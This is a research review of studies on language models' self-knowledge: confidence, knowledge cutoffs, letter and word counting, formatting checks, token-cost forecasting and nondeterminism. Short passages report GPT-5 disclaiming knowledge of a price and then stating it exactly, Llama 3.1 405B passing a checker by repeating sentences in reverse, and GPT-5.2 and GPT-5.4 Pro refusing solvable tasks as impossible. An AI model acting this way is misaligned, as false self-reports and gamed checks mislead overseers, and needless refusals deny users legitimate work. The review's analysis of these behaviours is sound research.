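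A record of past results can supply some of the missing evidence. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) store a model's graded attempts and, for each new task, look up the 50 most similar ones on which the model stated a similar confidence. If its stated confidence on those tasks was 90 percent but it succeeded on only 60 percent of them, the lookup returns 60 percent. The model then revises its estimate after reading the record, and the method averages the revised estimate with the lookup result. Using one answer per task, the method matched or beat the AUROC of confidence estimates based on agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons. A record from another model usually worked nearly as well, except where the two models fail on different tasks. This fits the view that most of the useful information about a model's errors is available to outsiders.

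### Does a model know which facts it has learned?

Confidence can also be too low. People often test whether a model can forecast markets by using past dates, which only works if the model doesn't already know what happened. Some testers check by asking the model what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this approach with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one type of question, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

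| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The accuracy figures cover 1,340 facts, made up of all 333 interest-rate decisions and the 1,007 prices and economic figures that a model couldn't get right by repeating last month's value. Interest rates stayed unchanged in 78 percent of months, so Qian and colleagues gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. Guessing would score about 27 percent overall. The share of claims covers all 2,226 facts.

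As a warning of errors, GPT-5's "I do not know" flags about 90 percent of its wrong answers on these figures, but also about 45 percent of its right ones. When the model claims to know, it is nearly always right. "I do not know" doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen an outcome, since GPT-5 then picks the right value 61 percent of the time. Some of these disclaimers may still be accurate, because recognising a share price among four options is easier than recalling it. The gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 picked the right value 59 percent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 percent of the time.

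GPT-5 was better at identifying where its knowledge ends than which earlier facts it had learned. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped for facts from after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023.

GPT-5 kept its knowledge of later events when told to answer as if it were an earlier date. Its claims to know the outcome fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 percent to 75. Told that it was the end of December 2020, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the exact figure, 55.51. Qian and colleagues advise testers to find the date after which a model's accuracy on dated facts falls to chance, and to use only later periods for forecasting tests.

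## Spelling, counting, length and formatting

GPT-5 can recall an old share price only if its training data included it, but a banned letter or a word over the limit is visible in the text itself. If a model's ability to identify an error depends on whether the evidence is in the text, it should catch these errors easily, unless tokenization obscures them.

### What a model knows about letters

Most models get their tokens from a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text into a new token. It then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so a given word always produces the same tokens. The word "cat" and the space before it usually become one token. The vocabulary also allows a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at",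 but those versions rarely appear in the model's input. The number that stands for the token does not show that the word has three letters or that the middle one is an "a".

A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled, because its training text includes acronyms, typing errors and words that someone has spelled out. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested this knowledge in open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters. It paired most of its letter tasks with the same task about words. For example, models had to say whether a word contains a certain letter and whether a sentence contains a certain word. If a model can answer the second question but not the first, it understands the task but has trouble with letters.

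The 2024 models spelled common words very well but often failed to use those spellings in other tasks. They did poorly when asked whether a word contained a given letter, although they could have spelled the word out and checked. Most did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was spelled more like a third, though all except one chose the word closer in meaning 76 to 93 percent of the time. The widest gap was in a task that required inserting a letter after every instance of another letter, where Command-R+ scored 72.8 points lower than on the same task with words.

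In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues gave models ordinary text split into tokens in ways that did not occur in training. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its usual performance when the splits were random and 90.8 percent when every character was its own token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 and 79.4 percent. To process such text, both models must have learned a good deal about what their tokens are made of.

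The same method shows how much of the trouble with letters comes from input that doesn't separate them. When Llama received words one character at a time, its accuracy at counting a letter rose from 66.5 percent to 73.5 percent. It still got more than a quarter of the counts wrong, so unseparated letters explain only part of its errors. On the CUTE tasks, splitting the text into characters lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points, probably because it was trained on so little text in that form.

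Tokens can also cause errors that look like bad arithmetic, and the wrong answers alone give no reason to suspect the tokens. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

### Counting words

Counting words should depend much less on spelling, since many common words are single tokens. In *Can I understand what I create?*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked seven models for 100 paragraphs of 50 to 149 words, then asked each model in a separate run how many words its paragraphs contained. GPT-4's answers matched the requested length 3 percent of the time, and no other model's answers matched more than 1 percent of the time.

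The 3 percent reflects both how well GPT-4 wrote to a requested length and how well it counted, so it doesn't prove that the model could not count the words in its own text. Tan and colleagues compared the model's count with the length they had requested, not with the real length. In their example, they asked for 56 words and the model later counted 63. If the paragraph really had 63 words, the model had missed the target but counted correctly.

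They also had the models write a second paragraph as long as the first, and checked whether each model gave both the same count. Llama3-8B, which had scored zero on the first test, scored 66 percent here. But a model that answered "100" every time would score perfectly.

In a newer test, a program does the counting. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve requirements, drawn from 36 kinds. One kind asks for the sentence "This text contains exactly N words", where N is the actual word count. For some of the 36 kinds, the table shows how often the models met the requirement when it was the only one in the task.

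| Requirement | Met |
|---|---|
| A set number of sentences | 100% |
| A set number of paragraphs | 100% |
| A list with a set number of bullet points | 99% |
| Sentences whose first letters spell a given word | 99% |
| A table with set numbers of rows and columns | 94% |
| No use of a given letter | 47% |
| No word used twice | 47% |
| A true statement of the text's own word count | 22% |

Tokenization does not explain this pattern well. Spelling a word with the first letters of sentences depends on letters, and the models nearly always managed it. Edman and colleagues suggest this is because acronyms and alliteration teach models more about first letters than about the rest of a word. Counting words hardly depends on letters, yet the models usually got it wrong. They could keep track of a handful of sentences but not of several dozen words. Vasileva likewise found that as requirements accumulated,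 performance fell fastest on those that a model has to track throughout the text.

A model may also state a false word count because it planned badly. If it states the count early in the text, it has to predict the length and then keep to it. It can count what it has written only if it states the count at the end.

The models also differed widely. GPT-5.5 met 98.4 percent of single requirements of all kinds, and Grok 4.1 met 54.9 percent. When GPT-5.5 had twelve requirements at once, it met only 53 percent of them. A near miss counts as a failure here, so a text of 48 words fails if the target is 50. This scoring is right for a form with a hard limit but harsh for an essay.

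A model can use written reasoning to count. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer. But counting in writing is not fully reliable. One task asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude drafted sentences, counted their words, found that one had eleven words instead of ten, and revised it. Its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied the program that checked the answers without any visible counting, by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

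### Doing the task, noticing the error and explaining it

A model that writes too many words might detect this when it rereads the text. Vasileva had three models check and revise their own answers. The share of answers that met every requirement did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, and rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These changes only roughly indicate what the models detected. Claude may have missed its errors, detected them without fixing them, or fixed some answers and spoiled as many others. The comparison is also slightly uneven because some second passes produced no answer.

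Writing the text again helped less than one might expect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If a model has a 20 percent chance of success on each text and its failures are independent, at least one of five texts will succeed 67 percent of the time. Vasileva tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. If failures were independent, the models' largest gains in success rate would have been 51 to 54 percentage points, but they were 22 to 24. The five texts nearly always differed, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too. Someone who compares several drafts to find errors of length or spelling will therefore miss many of them. Althoubi found similarly repeated wrong answers in reasoning models.

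Models are much better at correcting their errors when something else finds them. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on nine writing instructions it had failed to follow. After each attempt, they told it which requirement it had broken and how. It corrected all nine texts in fewer than five rounds, including some that had missed their word count by a wide margin. When told only that the text was wrong, it failed to correct three of the nine in 15 rounds. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 could fix such errors and mainly lacked a way to find them.

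GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the solvable tasks they failed, while Llama and Grok refused less than 1 percent of theirs. When a model refused on the grounds that the task was impossible, it was wrong about the task. It might still have been right that it was unlikely to succeed, but these figures can't show whether it was, because every refusal counts as a failure.

Explaining an error is a separate ability, which none of these scores measure. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" can say that it sees tokens rather than letters, because people have written a lot about this problem. By Lindsey's criteria, this explanation could be accurate without being grounded in anything that happened inside the model. It could also be wrong in a particular case, since Llama made many of its mistakes even when it received every letter separately.

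To test this properly, a tester could use Zheng and colleagues' method to present the same word in two different splits and see whether the model's explanation changes with the split. Their results give some reason to expect that it would not. The models understood text with unusual splits but treated it as if it contained spelling mistakes, though it had none. They apparently could not tell a change in their tokens from a change in the text.

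### Markup and the rendered page

A model formats a document by writing markup, such as asterisks for bold type, or by setting properties such as a paragraph's font size. Other software then draws the page. Vasileva's results suggest that models seldom get simple markup wrong when they have nothing else to attend to. Changing an existing document is harder, because the model also has to work out which parts to change.

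Rao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What to Format and How*, built a test from 500 formatting requests for Word documents in Chinese and English. They scored a model by the share of requested settings that ended up with the right value. In their method, the model first identifies the parts of the document the request refers to, then issues a command for each change. If Word returns an error, the model revises the command and tries again. If the command runs, the software reads back the new settings, and the model judges whether they match the instruction. If it judges that they don't, it tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.

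Rao and colleagues compared results with and without this verification. They looked separately at documents where only the model's own check had flagged a problem and documents where only a command had failed. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | The model objected to its own result | A command failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.88 | +6.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | +2.78 |
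| Qwen3-235B | +0.08 | +4.41 |
| GLM-4.6 | +0.68 | +1.42 |

Retrying after an error message helped every model, but acting on the model's own objections made almost no difference, and it made GPT-5 slightly worse. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the specialised knowledge to judge formatting, so they see violations in correct work and "fix" them. They may well be right, but the table does not show how many objections were unfounded. A flat score could also mean that the models objected to real faults and failed to repair them.

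The design of the check may be part of the problem, because it compares the new settings with the instruction only for the parts of the document that the model has already chosen. If the model enlarges the wrong heading to the right size, the check passes it. Rao and colleagues identify the choice of target as the main source of difficulty, so the check probably leaves out the evidence of the most common error. An error message from Word, by contrast, is a test from outside the model. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off and might check better with it on.

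When Rao and colleagues gave models images of the page as well as the markup, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.6 for Gemini, with the other models in between. The share of GPT-5's changes that were unwanted or wrong rose from 3.0 to 3.4 percent, while Gemini's fell slightly. The models used the images to find the parts they had to change, not to judge the finished page, so these results don't show whether a model would notice a table running off the edge.

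### Checking by model and by code

Su and colleagues compared several ways of checking whether a text follows its instructions. Each of their 820 English texts had two to ten requirements, including at least one about tone or topic and at least one that a program could check, such as a word count or a keyword. They created the 429 faulty cases by altering the instructions so that the text no longer satisfied them. A model wrote the texts, but the checkers were not reviewing their own work in its original conversation.

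In the simplest method, GPT-4.1 saw two examples and then judged the whole text. It passed 347 of the 429 faulty texts and flagged only 2 of the 391 sound ones. The table compares these results with those of more elaborate methods, all using GPT-4.1.

| Method | Faulty texts caught | Sound texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole text | 19% | 0.5% | 0.59 |
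| An optimised step-by-step prompt | 90% | 44% | 0.73 |
| A debate between three roles | 73% | 15% | 0.79 |
| A separate judgement of each requirement | 81% | 13% | 0.84 |
| The same, with code where code can decide | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |

The step-by-step prompt caught far more faults but also flagged nearly half of the sound texts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did somewhat better with the simplest method. It caught about 88 percent of the faulty texts and flagged about 29 percent of the sound ones, based on its published precision and recall.

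The last two rows of the table give the clearest evidence for using code. Both methods split the instructions into requirements and use a logic program to combine the verdicts. In one method GPT-4.1 judges the countable requirements itself, while in the other it writes a short program to check them. It caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it wrote programs. Su and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4.1 judged these requirements itself, it tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them.

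A model can still make errors when it writes a program to check a text. The full method missed 23 faulty texts because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the program, which then checked a version that met the requirements. A developer can prevent this by letting the program read the original file. Weaker models also struggle to decide what code can check. GPT-4o-mini tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". With the full method, it flagged about three quarters of the sound texts as faulty.

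A model and a rule-based program can also disagree about whether code follows the rules it was written under. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, asked teams of agents to write programs under rules such as using a certain styling method or avoiding a certain library. An auditing agent running on Anthropic's Opus judged that the code followed 96.3 percent of the rules, while a rule-based program found 95.0 percent. The auditor was more lenient in 29 disagreements and stricter in 11. Tang concludes that models overestimate their compliance.

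The gap is only 1.3 percentage points, and it may come from mistakes in the program. Tang's program first reported 73 failures in 1,482 checks, or 95.1 percent compliance, but Tang later found that 26 of those failures were the program's errors. With 47 real failures, compliance was 96.8 percent, slightly above the auditor's figure. The comparison gives 95.0 percent, so it may have used the uncorrected scores. If it did, some of the auditor's "lenient" verdicts were right. Tang also found a much larger gap in DeepSeek's self-assessments at first, but discarded that result after discovering that a platform fault had produced 18 identical files. These results are poor evidence that models overrate their own code.

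### When the program is wrong

More than a third of the failures that Tang's program first reported were false. Among other errors, it mistook words in comments for code and variable names for banned modules. This is an objection to rule-based checking, since a program that cannot tell a comment from code may be no more reliable than a model's judgment.

Vasileva's audit shows how such errors arise in checks of ordinary text. It covered an earlier version of the test, whose 30 checking programs had reported 55,962 failures, and disputed 5,733 of them (10.2 percent).

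| Cause of the disputed verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Notes that the model added about its answer | 3,721 |
| Markdown symbols | 892 |
| Code blocks | 503 |
| Numbered lists | 379 |
| Logic puzzles with more than one solution | 234 |
| Other differences in format | 342 |

(The cases add up to more than 5,733, so some probably have more than one cause.)

Most of these errors occur because programs read characters literally. When a model bolds the first letter of "Declining", it writes asterisks around the "D", and the program then treats an asterisk as the first letter of the sentence. Another program ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space, so it treats the "1." in a numbered list as a separate sentence. Full stops inside a code block have the same effect.

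The largest group is harder to classify. A model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note saying that it had avoided the letter "j". Vasileva counts these as errors of the program, and they made up 78 percent of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on this requirement. But the program was arguably right, because the instruction banned the letter from the whole response, including the note. Someone who wants only the essay can easily delete the note, but it is a real fault for someone who feeds the response straight into other software.

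Vasileva solved most of these problems by asking models to put their final answer between two tags, checking only the text inside, and removing the markdown symbols that had interfered with the programs. Notes and markdown account for about 80 percent of the disputed cases. But some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the program treated the quotation as the answer. This error affected more than 7,500 results before Vasileva corrected it.

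Reading a sample of the program's verdicts is a good way to find such errors, and a model can help. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine answers that had almost passed, then confirmed or rejected its objections by hand. For example, this review showed that the program for reading logic puzzle solutions had wrongly rejected 1,051 answers. Correcting that fault would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those puzzles from 15 to 59 percent.

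Programs can also be too lenient, and a sample of reported failures won't reveal that. Vasileva looked at answers that had passed and found that 82 percent of those accepted for including the right number of code blocks contained empty ones. The program had counted the markers without checking for content between them.

These mistakes are often easier to correct than a model's misjudgements, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time. A person who finds the rule can correct it and rerun the program on all the old outputs, as Vasileva and Tang both did. A model that estimates word counts has no such rule to correct, and prompting it to be stricter may only replace missed faults with false alarms. Before relying on a formatting checker, a developer should still test it on sound outputs that contain notes, bold type, code and numbered lists, and on outputs that are correctly formatted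 but empty.

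## Token use and cost

A reader can tell from an answer's text whether it meets a word limit, but not what it cost to produce. The cost is hard to infer even from an agent's full transcript, because rereading old text may cost more than writing new text.

### How the bill arises

An agent works in steps. At each step the model reads the whole history so far and writes a short reply, usually with a command in it. The result of the command then joins the history. Output tokens cost the most, because the model has to generate them one at a time. Fresh input, which the model hasn't read before, costs less. Cached input is the cheapest, because the vendor has stored the results of processing that text and can reuse them. At the 2025 prices that Bai and colleagues list for GPT-5, a million tokens cost $10 as output, $1.25 as fresh input and $0.125 as cached input. (Anthropic also charges for storing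 text in the cache.)

Suppose an agent starts with a history of 10,000 tokens and takes 50 steps. At each step the model writes 400 tokens and the command returns 1,600, so the history grows by 2,000.

| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 108,000 | 13.5 cents |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | 35.5 cents |
| Output | 20,000 | 20.0 cents |
| Total | 2,970,000 | 69.0 cents |

A cached token costs one eightieth as much as an output token, but the agent reads so many cached tokens that they cost more in total. If it had finished in 25 steps, cached reading and writing would each have cost about 10 cents, out of a total of 27 cents. Doubling the number of steps makes the bill two and a half times as large, because each step adds text that the agent reads again at every later step.

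Bai and colleagues found that reading cached input cost the most at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. Output can cost more at other prices. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90 to 94 percent of an agent's tokens, but at Kimi K3's list prices it accounted for 27 to 38 percent of the cost, and output for 50 to 54 percent. To forecast its own costs, a model would need the prices, the number of steps, how fast the history will grow and how much it will write.

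### Forecasts made before the work begins

Bai and colleagues ran agents based on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times on each of 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also gave each agent the same problems and tools but told it only to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix each problem. The agent could search the code and run the existing tests before estimating, and its instructions included a worked example.

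Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens had the highest correlation with actual use, 0.39, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between problems. Kimi K2 reached 0.38 for input tokens. The models tended to underestimate, most strongly for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. The worked example did not cause the underestimation. Without the example, most models did not give an estimate as instructed, and the two that did underestimated by more, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.21.

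As with poor calibration, a developer can correct consistent underestimation by rescaling the forecasts, but rescaling doesn't help when the forecasts barely distinguish cheap problems from expensive ones.

Forecasting can cost more than the task itself. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6 percent as much as doing the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32 percent as much. Forecasts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 cost more than twice as much as the task, but did not have the highest correlations.

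Human experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a developer also correlated only weakly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). Of the problems rated at over an hour, 11 percent used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

### How much of the error is chance

Even a model that understood a problem perfectly could not predict whether a particular run would be cheap or expensive. Bai and colleagues report differences between runs of the same problem as large as thirtyfold, but the average difference over 500 problems is twofold. A single problem with a ratio of 30 adds only 0.06 (30/500) to that average. For most problems, then, the cost varies between runs much less than the thirtyfold figure suggests.

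This luck limits the correlation that any forecast made beforehand can reach. Let B be the variance in average cost between problems, W the variance between runs of the same problem, and n the number of runs over which the tester averages the real cost. A forecaster that knew every problem's average cost exactly would have a correlation of

highest possible correlation = √(B / (B + W/n))

If B and W are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for single runs and 0.89 for the four-run averages that Bai and colleagues used. A ceiling as low as 0.39 with four runs would require W to be about 22 times B.

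Chance probably explains only a small part of the gap between 0.39 and a perfect correlation. A twofold difference between the highest and lowest of four runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly a third of average token use, and averaging over four runs halves that to a sixth. For chance to cap the correlation at 0.39, average token use would have to vary by only about 7 percent across problems, but the problem that used the most tokens used some 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. This calculation is rough, and problems that use more tokens also vary more from run to run, which lowers the cap somewhat.

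The rest isn't necessarily a lack of self-knowledge. Bai and colleagues argue that an agent has privileged access to what drives its costs, such as the structure of the code it will explore and the tools it will call. But another agent could inspect the same code and tools, so this is not privileged access in the strict sense. Testing for strict privileged access requires comparing the agent's predictions with an outside forecaster's.

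### A forecaster that doesn't ask the model

*TokenCast* provides such a comparison. It uses decision trees trained on records of past runs, and updates its forecast during a run from logged data such as the length of the last request, failed commands and the number of steps without progress. It models the number of tokens a stage uses as nL + b, where n is the number of calls to the model, L is the length of the history at the start of the stage, and b is all other tokens. If one stage adds g tokens to the history and the next makes m calls, the second stage uses an extra mg tokens.

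In one recorded run, a Qwen model had to answer a question about a long document and found the answer in its first call. It failed to save the answer because the file already existed, and needed five more calls to fix the problem. Each of those calls reread about 130,000 tokens, bringing the run's total to 787,465. After the failed save, the forecast rose from 526,000 tokens to 835,000.

The table compares *TokenCast* with the models' forecasts of their own token use on SWE-bench Verified. It shows how much smaller the average error was than from always predicting the median of past runs. The ranges cover six models.

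| Time of the forecast | Model's own forecast | *TokenCast* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 12–22% smaller | 8–32% smaller |
| After each call, for the remaining cost | 2–13% smaller | 30–54% smaller |

Cost forecasts made before a run were about equally good whether they came from the model itself or from a program trained on its past runs. The model's own forecast was better in 13 of 24 comparisons across the study's four sets of tasks. If models were unusually bad at predicting their own costs, the program should have clearly beaten them. The similar results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from how little anyone can know before the work starts.

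During a run, the models could see the record so far but made little use of it, and their forecasts were hardly better than the median. Chance cannot explain their poor performance, because it affects both methods equally.

The program had one advantage over the models, because it had learned from records of past runs and they had none. On task types missing from its records, its forecasts of the remaining cost had errors 47 percent larger than the models'. With records of 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 15 percent smaller. So the models may have been limited more by inexperience with what such runs usually cost than by a lack of access to their own states. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) also predicts the cost of other models' answers from the activations of a small outside model, and it outperformed other outside estimators in 69 of 72 comparisons.

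The models' forecasts were also overconfident. Before a run, the models gave ranges that were supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true cost. These ranges contained it only 53 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for *TokenCast*.

Asking the model repeatedly can cost more than it saves. The researchers replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven different budgets and stopped each run when a forecast suggested that it would go over. With *TokenCast*, this used 21 percent fewer tokens on average than a simple cap, and just as many runs reached their end. With the model's own forecasts, it used about 300,000 tokens per run, compared with 215,000 under the simple cap, because the forecasts alone took 166,000. Only 44 percent of runs reached their end, compared with 60 percent under the cap. (Reaching the end doesn't mean that the agent solved the problem.)

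### Recognising that the budget will not suffice

A developer may not need an exact forecast if the agent can warn that it is about to run out of money. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could give such warnings. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then showed each model its own run up to a certain step, how much it had used so far, and a budget. The model had to estimate a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible within the budget. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, SWE-bench problems, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space.

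In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models' estimated ranges were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Showing the models how much of the budget they had used was therefore not enough for them to predict in time that it would run out.

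Some of these late warnings may reflect poor judgement of the problem rather than of cost. Lin and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it went over budget or if the agent finished within budget without solving the problem. A model that thinks its faulty patch is nearly right will judge the task feasible even if it estimates its token use perfectly. The SWE-bench figures also exclude repeated reading of the history, so they don't measure whether a model can anticipate what is often the largest part of the cost.

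The warnings were still useful. The table shows what would have happened if the developer had stopped each run at the first one.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
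| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |

Stopping at the first warning lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on the search questions, where runs are short. These savings do not account for the cost of asking for the warnings, which could cancel them out, as it did when the model's own forecasts controlled the GPT-5.4 runs. A developer could reduce that cost by asking only every few steps.

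Simple arithmetic is sometimes a good substitute for a model's estimate. Lin and colleagues compared the models' warehouse estimates with a formula that assumes spending will continue at the same average rate. The models usually predicted storage use better than the formula did, but for money the formula was often as good.

Training improved models' judgments of whether they could finish a task more than their estimates of the remaining cost. On the puzzles, a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn the right answer format. The low starting figure gives this some support, since half of the test cases were feasible and guessing would have scored 50 percent. Even after further training, only 47 percent of the model's ranges contained the true remaining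 cost. On other tasks, models kept only 17 to 36 percent of the score they had reached on the task they trained on.

### Noticing waste that has already happened

Waste is often visible in the transcript, unlike future token use. Bai and colleagues found that agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more often in their expensive runs. In the less economical models, about half of all file actions were repeats. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off despite the extra spending.

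If blind spots depend on where the evidence is, a model should be better at noticing that it has opened a file six times than at predicting how much its run will cost. Neither Bai and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, nor *TokenCast* tested this. The researchers used a program to count repeated file views and did not ask the models to find them. The models' poor forecasts during a run don't answer the question, because a model could notice every repeated view and still not know how many more steps it needs.

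A tester could give a model the transcript of its own run, ask it to list the steps it could have skipped, and compare the list with a program's count of repeated file views. The count would need some checking by hand because not every repeated view is wasteful. An agent that reopens a file after editing it may be checking its work, so a model that flagged every such step would raise false alarms.

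## Randomness and repeatability

One run of an agent can cost twice as much as another on the same problem, and the two can end in different answers. A developer who tests a model once and then relies on it needs to know how often runs differ this way and whether the model can give any warning.

### Why the same request gives different answers

Much of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling, and a different token early in an answer can change everything the model writes after it. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but on most vendors' servers the outputs still vary.

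Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

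A language model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time. The server processes requests together in batches, which are larger when it is busy, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size to use the graphics chip efficiently. Engineers often attribute the variation to the chip's many processors, which may finish their work in a different order each time. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, the result never changed.

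The differences are usually tiny, and they change the text only where two tokens have nearly the same score. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When the engineers rewrote the software so that the batch no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model.

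Over longer periods, vendors also update the models behind their services, as *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) points out. An answer can then change even if the request and settings stay the same.

### What one answer reveals about the next

Suppose a model answers "Queens". It may have given that answer a probability of 99.9 percent or 51 percent, and the word looks the same in both cases. If the model gives answer a with probability pₐ, the chance that two independent runs agree is

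agreement = Σₐ pₐ²

The chance that two independently sampled answers match is 99.8 percent if one answer has a probability of 99.9 percent, and 50 percent if two answers have probabilities of 51 and 49 percent. A single answer doesn't show which case it came from.

A reader can roughly guess from the question whether a model would repeat its answer, since a request for a slogan leaves more room for variation than a request for a capital city. The model has better evidence, at least in principle, because it computed the scores of the alternatives, so its activations contain information about whether the choice was close. They don't contain information about how busy the server will be next time or what temperature someone will set. In a long answer, they also contain little information about how the text would have continued after a different early token.

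Rerunning a prompt can show whether a model's answer varies, but it can take many reruns. If a model gives a different answer in one run out of ten, five reruns have a 41 percent chance of revealing this. A developer would need 22 reruns for a 90 percent chance.

### How often answers change

Total scores usually vary little between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models answered a full set of exam questions five times, and the standard deviation of their scores was at most 0.6 percentage points. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and differences between the repeats accounted for about 4 percent of the variance.

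A stable total can still hide changes that cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, at settings meant to remove random sampling. The table shows results for four of the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A mismatch means the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the different wordings.

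| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common grade | Mismatch | Questions with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

The smallest of these models scored the same both ways because it gained as many right answers as it lost, but the grade differed on nearly a quarter of the questions. Only the two smallest Qwen models had mismatch rates above 23 percent. GPT-4.1's ranged from 3 percent on school maths to 14 percent on obscure facts. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent.

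On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded unattempted answers separately, so a change from an error to "I don't know" counts as a mismatch even though no right answer turned wrong. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrases asked the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of cases, so the meaning of a few questions may have shifted. Because the GPT models ran on a vendor's servers, batching may have caused some of their changes.

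Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question themselves before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but for some the share of wrong answers rose much more. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent correct and from 39.5 to 68.2 percent wrong. This happened because it declined to answer far less often, which is worse for a developer who wants a model to admit what it doesn't know.

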